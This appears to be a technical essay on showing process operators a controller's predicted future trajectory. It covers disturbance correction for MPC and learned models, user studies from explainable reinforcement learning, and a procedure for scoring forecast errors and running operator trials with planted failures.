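Every new rollout starts at the correct temperature and predicts a recovery that does not happen. With the fuel held constant, the prediction is even worse, because it shows the outlet temperature falling well below target. An operator might add fuel to prevent this drop, which would make the outlet hotter. A persistence forecast would be exactly right in both cases.

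A rollout therefore needs a disturbance estimate as well as a fresh starting point. An engineer can add this estimate to almost any learned model that predicts measured variables.

Schimperna, Bold and Worthmann (2025), in *Offset-free Nonlinear MPC with Koopman-based Surrogate Models*, do this with a short update rule. If F is the learned model and d the disturbance estimate,

dₖ = dₖ₋₁ + [xₖ − F(xₖ₋₁, uₖ₋₁) − dₖ₋₁].

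The bracketed term is the gap between the new measurement and the corrected prediction. The controller then adds dₖ to the model at every future step. On the heater, the first uncorrected prediction is 0.21 °C and the reading is 0.71 °C, so d becomes 0.50 °C. From then on, both curves stay at 0.71 °C, as they should.

The two dₖ₋₁ terms cancel, so this estimate is the latest one-step gap, which makes it sensitive to noise. A single reading that is 0.2 °C too high raises the far end of the fuel-held curve by 0.51 °C. Using 30% of each new gap cuts that rise to 0.15 °C, but the estimate then takes half an hour to include 88% of a new disturbance.

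The correction can also make a forecast worse if the gap comes from something other than a lasting disturbance. Suppose there is no disturbance, but fuel has 1.5 times the effect that the model assumes. When the outlet is 4 °C above target, the policy cuts the fuel. The model predicts that the outlet will fall to 1.17 °C above target, but it falls to 0.54 °C above. The correction treats the gap of −0.63 °C as a lasting disturbance, so the corrected forecast is 0.47 °C below target for the next step and settles at 0.89 °C below. At that next step, the real outlet is 0.07 °C above target, and the uncorrected model would have predicted 0.16 °C above.

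The rule fails here because most of the gap came from one large fuel cut and won't recur. Schimperna and colleagues prove that their controller reaches its target without a lasting error if the modelling error eventually becomes constant and the plant comes to rest. Their proof covers only the resting point, so the predicted curve may still be wrong on the way there. A display could show the size of the disturbance estimate and how much it has just changed, so an engineer can tell a steady correction from a sudden one.

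Another approach is the velocity form, which predicts each change in the output from earlier changes in the output and input. For the heater, the next temperature change is 0.607 times the last temperature change plus 0.787 times the latest fuel change. When the outlet is steady at 0.71 °C, both changes are zero, so the curve stays flat without a separate estimate of the gap between measured and predicted temperature. For this linear heater, the velocity form gives the same result as adding the latest gap at every step, and is equally sensitive to noise.

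*Development of a velocity form for a class of RNNs* (Ravasio, Abdulaziz and colleagues, 2025) applies the velocity form to recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from step to step. The controller is designed to remove lasting errors caused by constant disturbances and model-plant mismatch, and was tested on a simulated acid-neutralisation process, a standard nonlinear control problem. *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) compares the velocity form with an explicit disturbance estimate for controllers that predict directly from recorded data. The version with the explicit estimate excludes integrating variables such as tank level, which need a different correction, as they do in ordinary MPC.

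### When a learned model beats a linear one

The curve predicted by a linear step-response model can also be badly wrong on a strongly nonlinear plant, so a linear model is not always a safer choice for a display than a learned one.

Water drains from a simple tank at a rate proportional to the square root of the level, so the resting level is proportional to the square of the inflow. Suppose the tank rests at 0.65 m and the operator raises the inflow by half. A linear model fitted around 0.65 m predicts a new resting level of 1.30 m, but the real level climbs to 1.46 m. If the upper limit is 1.40 m, the predicted curve does not show the violation until bias correction has raised it far enough.

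A neural network can learn the bend if its data cover the higher levels. Data only from around 0.65 m do little to constrain its predictions at 1.46 m. A physics-informed model could predict accurately there from the same narrow data, because its equations already contain the square root and it has to learn only the outlet's flow coefficient. Its predictions will go wrong if the outlet starts to clog, but the engineer will know to check that coefficient.

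This is a good argument for building known physics into the model, but there is less evidence about long forecasts. In 2022, Lambert, Pister and Calandra wrote that some models with built-in physical structure needed less data for smooth systems, and that nobody had yet studied how such structure affects compounding error.

Schimperna and colleagues compared two learned models on a simulation of the four-tank process, which has the same square-root outflow in every tank. Both are Koopman models, which predict the tank levels along with quantities such as their squares and products, so that simple equations can describe a nonlinear plant. A pump's effect is the same at every level in the linear model but can depend on the levels in the bilinear one.

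Without a disturbance estimate, both controllers stopped short of the target, and the linear version stopped further away. With the estimate, the lasting error disappeared, but the linear version approached the target noticeably more slowly, so the other version's extra complexity was worthwhile. The extra complexity made little difference on an oscillator, where the two corrected controllers behaved almost identically.

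This is some of the most relevant recent evidence, but it applies only partly to displays. The results are control errors rather than forecast errors, and a controller that replans every 25 seconds can do well even with a poor 20-minute forecast. The linear version differs from the step-response curves in commercial MPC. The training data came from random combinations of tank levels, which nobody could set up at will on a working plant.

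Other process benchmarks have the same gap. *Comparing Model-based Control Strategies for a Quadruple Tank System* (2025) compares simple loops, linear MPC and nonlinear MPC on both a real and a simulated four-tank system. Its nonlinear model comes from physical equations rather than a neural network, and both MPCs were tuned by trial and error, so a difference in control could come from either the tuning or the model. *PC-Gym* (2024) provides simulated chemical processes for comparing RL with traditional controllers, and these are also convenient for measuring forecasts.

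There is no established number of minutes for which a process operator can trust a learned model's rollout. The most useful experiment would fit a learned model and an industrial step-response model to the same ordinary plant records, give both a disturbance correction, and compare their errors at 10, 30 and 60 minutes. No such comparison seems to have been published for a stirred-tank reactor or the four-tank process, and the robot results can't substitute for one.

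## Studies and plants that show people a learned controller's predicted future

An accurate rollout is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning, which tries to make a policy's behavior understandable, have tested several ways of showing people a controller's predicted future. Most participants were members of the public watching simple games. Even tests like these used to be uncommon. Hickling, Zenati and colleagues (2022) report in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* that Wells and Bednarz reviewed 25 papers from 2017 to 2019 and were disappointed by how little testing they found.

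### Which explanations people prefer

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, run a policy through a model of its environment and turn the predicted states into sentences. Their example program crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. For the small heater, an explanation of a single move might be "I will cut the fuel by 1.6%". An explanation of the whole policy might add that the controller will reverse most of the cut five minutes later and that the outlet will be close to target in fifteen minutes.

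In a pilot survey, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations for the grid and chose the one that helped them more. They tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy and those with plenty of information. Van der Waa and colleagues note that explaining the next move may have seemed trivial because it was usually obvious in such a simple task. The participants didn't have to predict anything, so the survey measured only their preferences.

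### Working out what the controller wants

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, gave people a task with right and wrong answers. They trained three simulated cars to drive on a highway, with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants watched four scenes for each car and judged which of two behaviors it prioritized.

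One group saw a video, made with a method called COViz, in which the car followed its chosen path while a red rectangle showed where it would have gone if it had started with its second-best move. Another group saw bars showing the predicted reward from each behavior. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw the scenes without any explanation. The first study analyzed answers from 115 people recruited online.

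| What people saw | Correct answers | Satisfaction (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 31% | 5.40 |
| Two futures | 42% | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 5.06 |
| Two futures and reward bars | 64% | 5.29 |

The combination helped people understand the cars significantly better than anything else did, but neither satisfaction nor people's confidence in their answers differed significantly between the groups. In a second study, 49 people tried all three explanations and again did best with the combination, scoring 63%. Yet 53% of them ranked it last, and 57% ranked the two futures first, although they had scored only 40% with them.

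Amitai and colleagues say that the futures and the bars each worked better than guessing. This is puzzling, because guessing between two behaviors should be right half the time. The survey may have offered more options or used stricter scoring than the example question suggests. Neither possibility would affect the advantage of combining the two, because every group answered the same kind of question.

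A plant display could plot the heater's predicted temperature next to a bar for each part of the predicted reward. The highway studies are a reason to try this, but they tested whether people could identify a car's priorities, and an operator also needs to know when the plant will exceed a limit.

Changing only one move is also a poor way to show an alternative on a plant. Suppose the heater's outlet is 4 °C above target and the policy is u = −0.4x, as before. If the controller delays its first fuel cut by five minutes, the outlet is 1.3 °C hotter at five minutes than it would have been without the delay, but only 0.1 °C hotter at fifteen. The two curves soon merge because the policy corrects for the delay. Amitai and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest forcing a sequence of different moves. On a slow plant, an operator's "what if" question should likewise cover a period long enough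 to affect the outcome.

A display can draw the alternative curve in full or show only its difference from the controller's plan. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, compared complete descriptions of a policy with descriptions of how it differed from a policy people already knew. The complete descriptions generally worked better when they were shorter or the same length, and no worse when they were longer. Drawing both curves in full is therefore probably safer, although the study did not test curves.

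### Predicting what the controller will do

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict a program's behavior directly. They trained the program to reach a goal from one room of a four-room grid. It usually succeeded from that room but failed from the room used in the test. Participants watched ten videos of the program and then answered ten questions. For each question, they saw the program at a new starting point and picked which of three videos showed what it did next.

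Participants who had watched ordinary runs from the training room were right only 4% of the time. Accuracy was 15% for those who had watched runs from the same room that included moments when the program strongly favoured one move, and 36% for those who had watched runs that started all over the grid. Guessing would have scored 33%. In a separate task, participants predicted whether the program would succeed or fail, and the kind of video they had watched made no significant difference.

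The first two groups did much worse than guessing because they had seen videos of the program succeeding, and one of the wrong answers always showed a success. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants seemed to assume that a program that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. An operator who has watched a learned controller run smoothly for months could make the same mistake when the plant moves to an unfamiliar state. With only ten people in each group, the exact percentages are unreliable, but a drop from 33% to 4% is unlikely to be due to chance.

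Showing people more varied runs removed the false impression but taught them little about the program. The videos also showed past runs, not forecasts. Someone with an accurate rollout from the new starting point could have read the answer off the screen, so the study doesn't show how well a predicted curve would work. A harder and more useful test of such a display is whether people notice when the curve is wrong.

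*RACCER* (2023) describes a larger study, in which 153 online participants saw situations where a program would have chosen a different move. For the heater, a similar explanation could tell the operator that the controller would have cut the fuel by 0.4% instead of 1.6% if the outlet had been 1 °C above target instead of 4. Participants who saw RACCER's explanations predicted the program's moves with 76% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without the score of the comparison group, which saw explanations from an older method. Even a perfect score would show only that people had learned the controller's rule, and an operator also has to know how the plant will respond.

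### Finding out why a controller failed

A learned model can also help people work out why a controller failed. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, used a version of DreamerV3 that had learned to make coffee in a game. The researchers then moved, blocked or removed objects, which made the program fail. Seventy people watched four such failures. To identify the cause of each, they had to choose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

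Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of each failure. The 37 people in the treatment group also saw an image beside each snapshot showing how the surroundings would have had to look for the program to choose the right move. A second model, trained on the program's experience in reverse order, generated these images. Singh and colleagues write that the images significantly improved people's understanding of the program, and that people found the task less demanding and were more satisfied.

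The images also increased trust in the program, which may not be a good result, because participants had just watched it fail four times. They may have trusted it more because they knew when it would fail, or because the report looked more thorough. Only the first reason would justify leaving a controller on at a plant.

*ACTER* (2024) tested a similar idea with sixty online participants, who learned about failures that a different earlier move could have prevented. Both groups saw which move to change, but only one saw what to replace it with. The extra detail did not help non-experts diagnose or correct failures. According to the paper, the task required people to reason through long chains of events.

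That may explain the different results, since the people interpreting the coffee failures could compare two pictures side by side. If so, a plant display should put expected and actual readings next to each other. If the heater's fuel valve sticks, for example, the operator could see the expected fuel flow beside the measured flow instead of having to work out the fault from the shape of the temperature curve.

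In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) asked experts to use cause-and-effect diagrams to study a program that plays a strategy game. The diagrams show how quantities such as the number of each side's soldiers and buildings influence one another. Participants found them useful for inspecting high-level strategies. A similar diagram for the refinery heater could show the indirect link between crude flow and stack oxygen. It would complement a predicted curve, because it shows what affects what but not when.

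### Process control without operators

TalkToAgent, the software Kim and colleagues built for the quadruple tank, is closer to what a control room would use than any of these games. It plots the future reward at each step and can split that reward by objective. In one example, the plots showed that the controller would first reduce the error in one lower tank and then bring both tanks to their targets.

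This controller was trained with γ = 0.9 and 20-second steps, so an error 200 seconds ahead counts about a third as much as the same error now. A plot that keeps this weighting helps explain why the controller tolerates a later error, but an operator could underestimate how large that error will be. Plotting the predicted tank levels in their own units avoids this problem.

Users can also ask what would happen under a different kind of controller, such as one that only switches the pumps between two settings. A language model writes a program for the new controller, and a second language model checks that the program does what the user asked. The software then runs the program in the simulator and compares the result with the original policy's.

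Kim and colleagues tested the software with 90 example questions, 20 of them about expected outcomes, and counted how often language models chose the right type of calculation. The best model did so 97.5% of the time. The researchers judged the plots and written explanations themselves and found them accurate and intuitive. No operator had to use a prediction to make a decision. The rollouts ran in the policy's own training simulator, so the tests couldn't measure how far the predictions would drift from a real plant's behavior.

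Patel and colleagues likewise evaluated CrystalBox by its accuracy, its speed and worked examples, and did not run a study with network operators. One of their examples is a good argument for showing people a controller's predicted future. A video-streaming controller chose medium quality in one situation and high quality in another, although recent network conditions were similar. LIME, a popular method that ranks the inputs that most influenced a decision, listed the same inputs both times. CrystalBox's predictions differed because they showed high quality making the video stall in the first situation.

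### What plants offer instead

Explanations based on a controller's inputs are nevertheless common and need no forecast. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a policy in simulation to run a factory's air compressors. The policy used about 4% less energy than the installed industrial controller. They explain the policy in three ways, none of which shows the future air pressure.

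First, they feed the policy made-up situations, such as rising demand at several different pressures, and check whether it switches the compressors sensibly. Next, they calculate how much each input affects the policy's move:

gⱼ = |∂π / ∂sⱼ|,

where sⱼ is one input, such as the tank pressure. Finally, a method called SHAP divides the credit for each move among the inputs. The pressure and the forecast of demand turned out to matter most, which makes physical sense. These checks can reveal a badly trained policy before it runs the plant, so they are valuable to the engineer who has to approve it.

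An operator would learn much less from the sensitivity and the fuel move, because neither shows how quickly the outlet will cool. The heater policy u = −0.4x has a sensitivity of 0.4 on any heater, and it makes the same fuel move whenever the outlet is 4 °C above target. Five minutes later, though, the outlet will be 1.17 °C above target on a heater with a gain of 2, and 0.54 °C above on one with a gain of 3.

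Bezold and colleagues already have most of what a predicted curve needs. Their simulation calculates the next tank pressure from

p(t+Δt) = p(t) + ΔV p(t) / V,

where V is the volume of the tank and ΔV is the air supplied minus the air used. If a 10 m³ tank is at 7 bar and the factory uses 0.1 m³ more air than the compressors supply, the pressure falls by 0.07 bar. The policy already receives a demand forecast, so an engineer could run it through this equation and plot the pressure for as long as that forecast lasts. A wrong demand forecast would then make both the policy's move and the curve wrong.

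Published results from working installations often concern performance rather than displays. Bezold and colleagues cite DeepMind's use of RL to cool data centres, with efficiency gains of up to 40%, but we can't tell from that figure what the people supervising the cooling could see. The same question applies to Yokogawa's reinforcement-learning control at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant. Anyone considering a similar controller would benefit from asking the vendor to show them the operator's screen and explain whether it displays a predicted future, which model produces the prediction, and what it assumes if someone switches the controller off.

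None of the studies in this section tested a rollout on trained process operators. A vendor may have done so privately, but the published results with online participants are weak evidence of how operators would respond. Operators know their plant far better than a volunteer knows a game they have just learned, so they might spot an implausible curve sooner. They also watch for hours rather than minutes, and may have stopped checking the curve by the time it goes wrong. Goillau's experiment at the batch kettle is still closer to operators' situation than the online studies are, although its pens only extended a trend and it did not involve a learned controller.

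## Testing a predicted-trajectory display before operators rely on it

An engineer who wants to know how far operators can rely on a predicted curve has to measure its errors at the plant and then watch operators work with it. Software such as Honeywell's Forge Profit Performance Monitor scores the controller by estimating the profit a plant loses through poor advanced control. That score isn't enough to judge the curve, because a profitable controller can still display inaccurate predictions.

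Six steps cover both tasks, for either an MPC or a learned controller. Most are adapted from weather forecasting, MPC monitoring or the testing of nuclear control rooms.

| Step | Established practice | Proposal for predicted curves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Store the curves | Mirror Plant logs its forecast alarms | Save every whole curve with the limits in force |
| 2. Split each miss | MPC monitoring analyses prediction errors | Rerun the model with the moves actually made |
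| 3. Score each horizon | Weather forecasters compare forecasts with simple baselines | Use the result to decide where the curve ends |
| 4. Score limit crossings | Weather forecasters count hits, misses and false alarms | Count only warnings that leave time to act |
| 5. Repeat for abnormal conditions | Weather forecasters score different conditions separately | Separate out saturated MVs and manual running |
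| 6. Run a trial with operators | Nuclear plants test control rooms with failed instruments | Plant failures in the prediction itself |

### Storing every curve as drawn

At every control cycle, the display should save each curve exactly as it appeared, along with the move plan, the limits, the steady-state targets, the disturbance estimate and the controller's mode. Engineers can't reliably reconstruct a curve months later, because by then operators have changed the limits and someone may have refitted the model. For a learned controller, the display should also save the versions of the policy and the dynamics model.

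The record takes little storage. Saving two 85-point curves a minute for each of the 64 CVs on the Burnaby Refinery's controller produces about 16 million numbers a day, or roughly 60 megabytes.

It is best to collect several weeks of predicted curves before operators can see them. Operators who see a correct warning may act on it and prevent the violation, which will make the warning look like a false alarm.

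The measurements need checking too. According to the *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, an online guide hosted by the World Meteorological Organization, forecasters mostly ignore observation errors, which is acceptable if those errors are much smaller than the forecast errors. At a plant, a frozen thermometer makes a persistence forecast look perfect, and a substituted value does the same for the controller's predicted trajectory. The engineer should exclude such periods from the scores but keep the records, which are useful in the operator trial.

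### Splitting a miss into replanning and model error

The gap between a stored curve and the later measurement can be misleadingly small when the model is wrong. In the small heater example, the true gain is 3 °C per 1% of fuel, but the model uses a gain of 2. With a target of 102 °C, the first planned prediction for the outlet was 102.18 °C after 15 minutes, and the measured temperature was 101.99 °C, only 0.19 °C lower.

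But the controller didn't follow that plan. It added 1.40% of fuel, as planned, then took off 0.61% and another 0.11%. To find what the model would have predicted for those moves, the engineer goes back to the saved starting state, keeps the disturbance estimate as it was, and reruns the model with the recorded fuel. The rerun gives 101.33 °C, and the miss splits into

measured − drawn = (measured − rerun) + (rerun − drawn),

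−0.19 = 0.66 − 0.85.

The model's prediction was 0.66 °C too low for the moves the controller made, but replanning offset most of that error. With a perfect model, the outlet would have reached 101.82 °C at the same moment, and the drawn curve would have missed by 0.36 °C, entirely because of replanning. An engineer who compared only the total misses would therefore prefer the wrong model to the perfect one.

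The split doesn't explain why the controller changed its plan. Here the outlet was hotter than predicted, so the controller cut the fuel further than it would have with a perfect model. Model error therefore caused part of the replanning.

For a learned controller, the engineer reruns the prediction with the recorded moves in place of the policy's simulated ones. A further rerun that also uses the recorded temperature of the incoming oil shows how much of the remaining error came from assuming that measured disturbances would stay constant. The error that remains after both reruns combines model error, unmeasured disturbances and noise. A network that predicts outcomes directly has no dynamics model to rerun, so the engineer can measure only its total error.

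Free predictions need a rerun even more than planned ones. If the refinery heater's free prediction ends at 368 °C and the controller then holds the outlet at 365 °C, the 3 °C gap is not evidence that the prediction was wrong.

Engineers who maintain MPCs already do something similar. *MPC Performance Monitoring of a Rigorously Simulated Industrial Process*, by Pannocchia, Bottai and De Luca, analyses the sequence of prediction errors to find out whether poor control comes from a wrong model or a wrong assumption about disturbances. Using reruns to judge what an operator saw is a proposal, but it is easy to carry out once the curves are saved.

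### Error at each horizon

The engineer next averages the size of the error separately for 5 minutes ahead, 10 minutes ahead and so on, for the total miss and for the part that remains after the rerun. An average error of 1.2 °C means little by itself, because some variables hardly move in an hour and others swing widely. Weather forecasters therefore measure skill, the improvement over a simple reference forecast. Florida State University's *Forecast Verification* gives the general formula, and for an average error, which is zero for a perfect forecast, it reduces to

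skill = 1 − (curve's error / reference forecast's error).

In this invented example, the reference is a persistence forecast.

| Time ahead | Curve's error (°C) | Persistence forecast's error (°C) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.2 | 1.5 | +20% |
| 60 minutes | 2.4 | 2.0 | −20% |

At 60 minutes, assuming that the temperature will stay where it is would be more accurate than the predicted curve, so the curve should stop earlier. If both errors grow at a steady rate, they are equal at about 43 minutes, but the engineer can use stored curves to compute the actual errors at every horizon in between.

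A straight line through recent smoothed readings is the other baseline worth computing. Some of the past experiments suggest that operators get much of the benefit of a prediction just from seeing the trend. If the straight line's error at 30 minutes were 1.1 °C, the plant could draw that line instead of maintaining a model for the display.

If the display draws an uncertainty band, the engineer should also count how often the measurement falls inside it. A band labelled 90% that contains only 70% of the measurements is too narrow, and operators will trust the prediction more than they should.

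Thousands of stored curves provide less evidence than the same number of independent predictions because the curves overlap. Two 60-minute predictions made a minute apart cover 59 of the same minutes, so one bad hour worsens the scores of many curves. WMO recommends calculating error bounds for the scores, for example by bootstrapping, which recalculates the score many times on random resamples of the record. Resampling whole days instead of single curves keeps overlapping predictions together.

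MPC monitoring has also moved toward using prediction errors over several future steps, as in *Multi-step Prediction Error Approach for MPC Performance Monitoring* by Zhao, Chu and colleagues. A display test has to measure the error at each horizon separately, though, because testers can't tell from one combined number where the displayed trajectory should end.

### Scoring the warnings

Operators often care less about the exact temperature than about whether it will cross a limit. A second WMO guide starts by defining the event. On the refinery heater, an event might be five minutes or more above the limit in force. A warning might be a curve that crosses the limit at least ten minutes ahead, if the operator needs ten minutes to respond. Repeated warnings of the same crossing should count once, because a curve redrawn every minute could otherwise produce twenty hits for a single event.

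Suppose, in another invented example, that the outlet crossed its limit 40 times in the test period.

| | Crossing followed | No crossing followed |
|---|---|---|
| Curve crossed the limit | 30 | 60 |
| Curve stayed inside the limit | 10 | Most of the record |

The display caught 30 of the 40 crossings, a hit rate of 75%. But it gave 90 warnings, and only a third of them were right. The engineer needs both figures, because a display that warned all the time would never miss a crossing. The hit rate is also uncertain because there were only 40 crossings, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%.

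The share of all predictions that were right is almost useless here. A tutorial at 4IWVM, a 2009 workshop on forecast verification, gives a table of 2,800 tornado forecasts, 96.8% of them correct. But the forecasters predicted only 30 of the 50 tornadoes, and 70 of their 100 warnings were false. Someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. WMO's guide includes one alternative, the threat score, which divides the hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. This leaves out the uneventful hours that were predicted correctly. The invented display's threat score is 30%.

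Whether 60 false warnings are too many depends on how much harm a missed crossing does. WMO gives the example of fog at airports, where forecasters may be right to warn too often because unexpected fog is so expensive. Suppose the heater's display warned whenever the curve came within 1 °C of the limit, and so caught 36 crossings but gave 120 false warnings. It would catch 6 more crossings but give 60 more false warnings, which is worthwhile only if a missed crossing does more than ten times as much harm as a false warning. I would put the threshold higher than ten, because operators who stop believing the display will ignore its correct warnings too.

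These counts suit a planned prediction. A free prediction that crosses the limit isn't a false alarm if the controller's later moves prevented the crossing, so the engineer should score free predictions only over periods when the MVs didn't move, or against a rerun.

### Upsets, saturated valves and new operating points

Most of the data behind an overall score come from quiet running, as do most of a learned model's test data, so WMO's advice to group similar conditions and score each group separately applies here too. Suppose 10 of the 40 crossings in the invented example happened while the fuel was at its lower limit, and the display caught only 2 of them. Its hit rate would be 20% in those conditions and 93% in all others. The overall rate of 75% would hide the display's poor performance when the controller can't cut the fuel any further and the operator has to act.

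Pooling can also inflate the skill score. Suppose a heater runs at about 100 °C for half the year and 110 °C for the other half, and the engineer uses the annual average of 105 °C as the reference forecast. The reference is then wrong by about 5 °C all year, so a curve with an average error of 1 °C gets a skill score of 80%, even if forecasting the usual temperature for each half of the year would have been just as accurate.

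At a minimum, the engineer should separate upsets, periods with an MV at its limit, the first days at a new operating point, and hours when operators ran the plant by hand. MPC monitoring may leave some of these out. *Performance Monitoring for Model Predictive Control Maintenance*, for instance, covers only fully automatic, steady-state operation, although it notes that operators switching the controller off can be a sign that something is wrong. A display test should include the hours after operators switch the controller off, when they rely on the free prediction.

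Some groups will contain only a handful of events. Replaying records of past upsets through the display adds a few more, provided nobody used those records to fit the model. A simulator can supply the rest, but simulated upsets are weaker evidence, especially for a policy trained in that simulator.

The scores also go out of date. Chen and Yu (2013) write in *Closed-Loop Subspace Projection Based State-Space Model-Plant Mismatch Detection and Isolation* that industrial MPCs often perform much worse after a period of operation because of model-plant mismatch, faulty instruments and changes in disturbances, among other causes. The logging should therefore continue after the display goes live, and the display should be tested again whenever a learned controller is retrained.

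### A simulator trial with planted failures

A curve with good scores can still mislead its reader. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012) gives detailed guidance on testing control rooms with operators. Refineries don't have to follow it, but much of it is easy to apply there.

Participants should be people who will use the display, not trainers or engineers. The NRC excludes members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations and crews chosen for performing well. The people running the trial must not have worked on the design either. The NRC also warns against filling the trial with scenarios that are easy to run, familiar or likely to end well, and asks for some in which instruments fail or people have to monitor an important automatic system.

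Planting failures in the prediction takes this a step further. Four would cover most of the dangers for the heater.

| Planted failure | What the curve shows | What the raw trends show | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A growing disturbance with the fuel at its lower limit | A flat line inside the limit | A steady climb | Send more oil through the tubes |
| A frozen thermometer | A temperature near target | No noise, while fuel and stack oxygen change | Check another instrument |
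| A wrong gain at a new operating point | An end point below the limit | Readings above each earlier curve | Move away from the limit |
| A disturbance missing from a rollout | With the fuel held, a fall below target | A steady temperature | Leave the fuel alone |

Most scenarios should have accurate curves, because operators who see a failure every time will soon ignore the display. Each crew should also work through comparable scenarios with past trends alone, so that testers can tell whether the curve made anyone slower to notice a fault. The NRC advises balancing the scenarios and their order across crews, since random assignment works only with many crews.

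The trial should measure when operators detect the problem, when they take over and how much they use the raw trends. In the earlier example of a growing disturbance, the first sign appears after 5 minutes and the outlet reaches its limit at 30. If extra oil takes 10 minutes to have its effect, the operator has to act by minute 20. Suppose crews act at minute 12 with trends alone and at minute 23 with the curve (both figures are invented). The curve has then delayed them by 11 minutes, and they act too late to prevent the violation. The trial should also count it as an error when operators take over from a controller that was coping.

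Eye tracking and a record of which pages operators open can show whether they still look at the measurements, and Ranjan and Kaisare's testbed already collects this sort of data. The NRC distinguishes measures that decide whether a design passes from those that help explain the result. Timely takeover should decide whether the display passes, while eye movements can help explain why it did or didn't. The engineer should set the pass mark before the trial, for example that crews with the predicted curve must act in time on every planted failure and no later than crews without it.

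At the end of some runs, the tester can ask the operator where the temperature will be in 20 minutes if the controller stays on, and where it will be if someone switches it off now. If the two curves differ but the operator gives the same answer to both questions, the operator has mistaken the controller's plan for a forecast. Asking only at the end avoids drawing attention to the curve during the run.

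The NRC points out that participants may try to produce the result they think the testers want, and that testers can give hints without meaning to. Standardized instructions reduce both problems. They should explain what the curve is, as normal training would, without saying that some curves will be wrong.

Little existing evidence could replace a trial. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) notes that most of the findings it cites came from college students doing simplified tasks, and that researchers still need to check them with professional operators. Testing can start before the console is finished. Idaho National Laboratory describes how to spread tests across the design process, and an afternoon of asking operators to read printed curves could expose a confusing label before anyone writes software. But even a good trial lasts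 only days, so it can't reproduce the habits operators form over months of seeing accurate curves.

### Design choices that the results should settle

The first version of the display should show both the free and the planned prediction for the few variables that matter at the moment. If operators confuse the two in the trial, a simpler design would show the planned prediction in normal running and put the free prediction next to the controller's off switch, where operators will see it before they turn the controller off. If the free prediction fails its reruns, engineers should fix the model before the display includes that curve.

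The horizon scores determine where to cut the curve. In the invented example, it would end at about 43 minutes on average. If the curve beat the baselines for only 15 minutes with the fuel at its limit, the display could shorten it whenever the fuel reached that limit. The display can't shorten the curve for an unmeasured disturbance that it hasn't yet detected, which is a reason to choose a cautious length for normal running too. Cutting off the far end is more abrupt than fading it but seems safer until a trial shows otherwise, because students in one past experiment steered by the end of the curve.

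Leaving an earlier predicted curve on the screen lets operators see how accurate it was. Replanning makes this comparison less clear for a planned prediction, so the display could draw the rerun instead. On the small heater, the rerun would show the wrong gain, which was not visible in the old plan. One such line per variable, from perhaps 30 minutes ago, is probably enough.

Labels should show whether a curve is a plan or a forecast, and whether a value was measured or calculated. The NRC's 2025 report calls for displays that let operators distinguish directly sensed values from computed ones, because a faulty sensor can distort every value computed from its readings. The questions at the end of the runs will show whether operators understand labels such as "if the controller completes its plan", or a note that the curve comes from a separate model.

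The display also needs rules for removing the curve. Some can act at once, such as when a measurement fails or an MV leaves the range the model covers. Another could compare recent reruns with a persistence forecast and remove the curve when the reruns have been less accurate for some time. This rule always acts late, because nobody knows the error of a 30-minute prediction until 30 minutes have passed.

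When the predicted curve is withdrawn, operators need to be able to see that it is no longer valid. The NRC's 2025 report recommends a distinct change in the display when information becomes invalid, so leaving the last curve frozen on the screen would be a serious mistake. It also recommends that designers consider whether operators should stop using a failed display and how well they can switch to a backup. Here the backup is the plot of past readings, which should stay in the same place, with a short explanation of why the curve is missing. The curve will often be withdrawn during an upset, when operators are busiest, so at least one trial scenario should include a withdrawal to test whether operators continue with the past readings or lose time looking for the curve.
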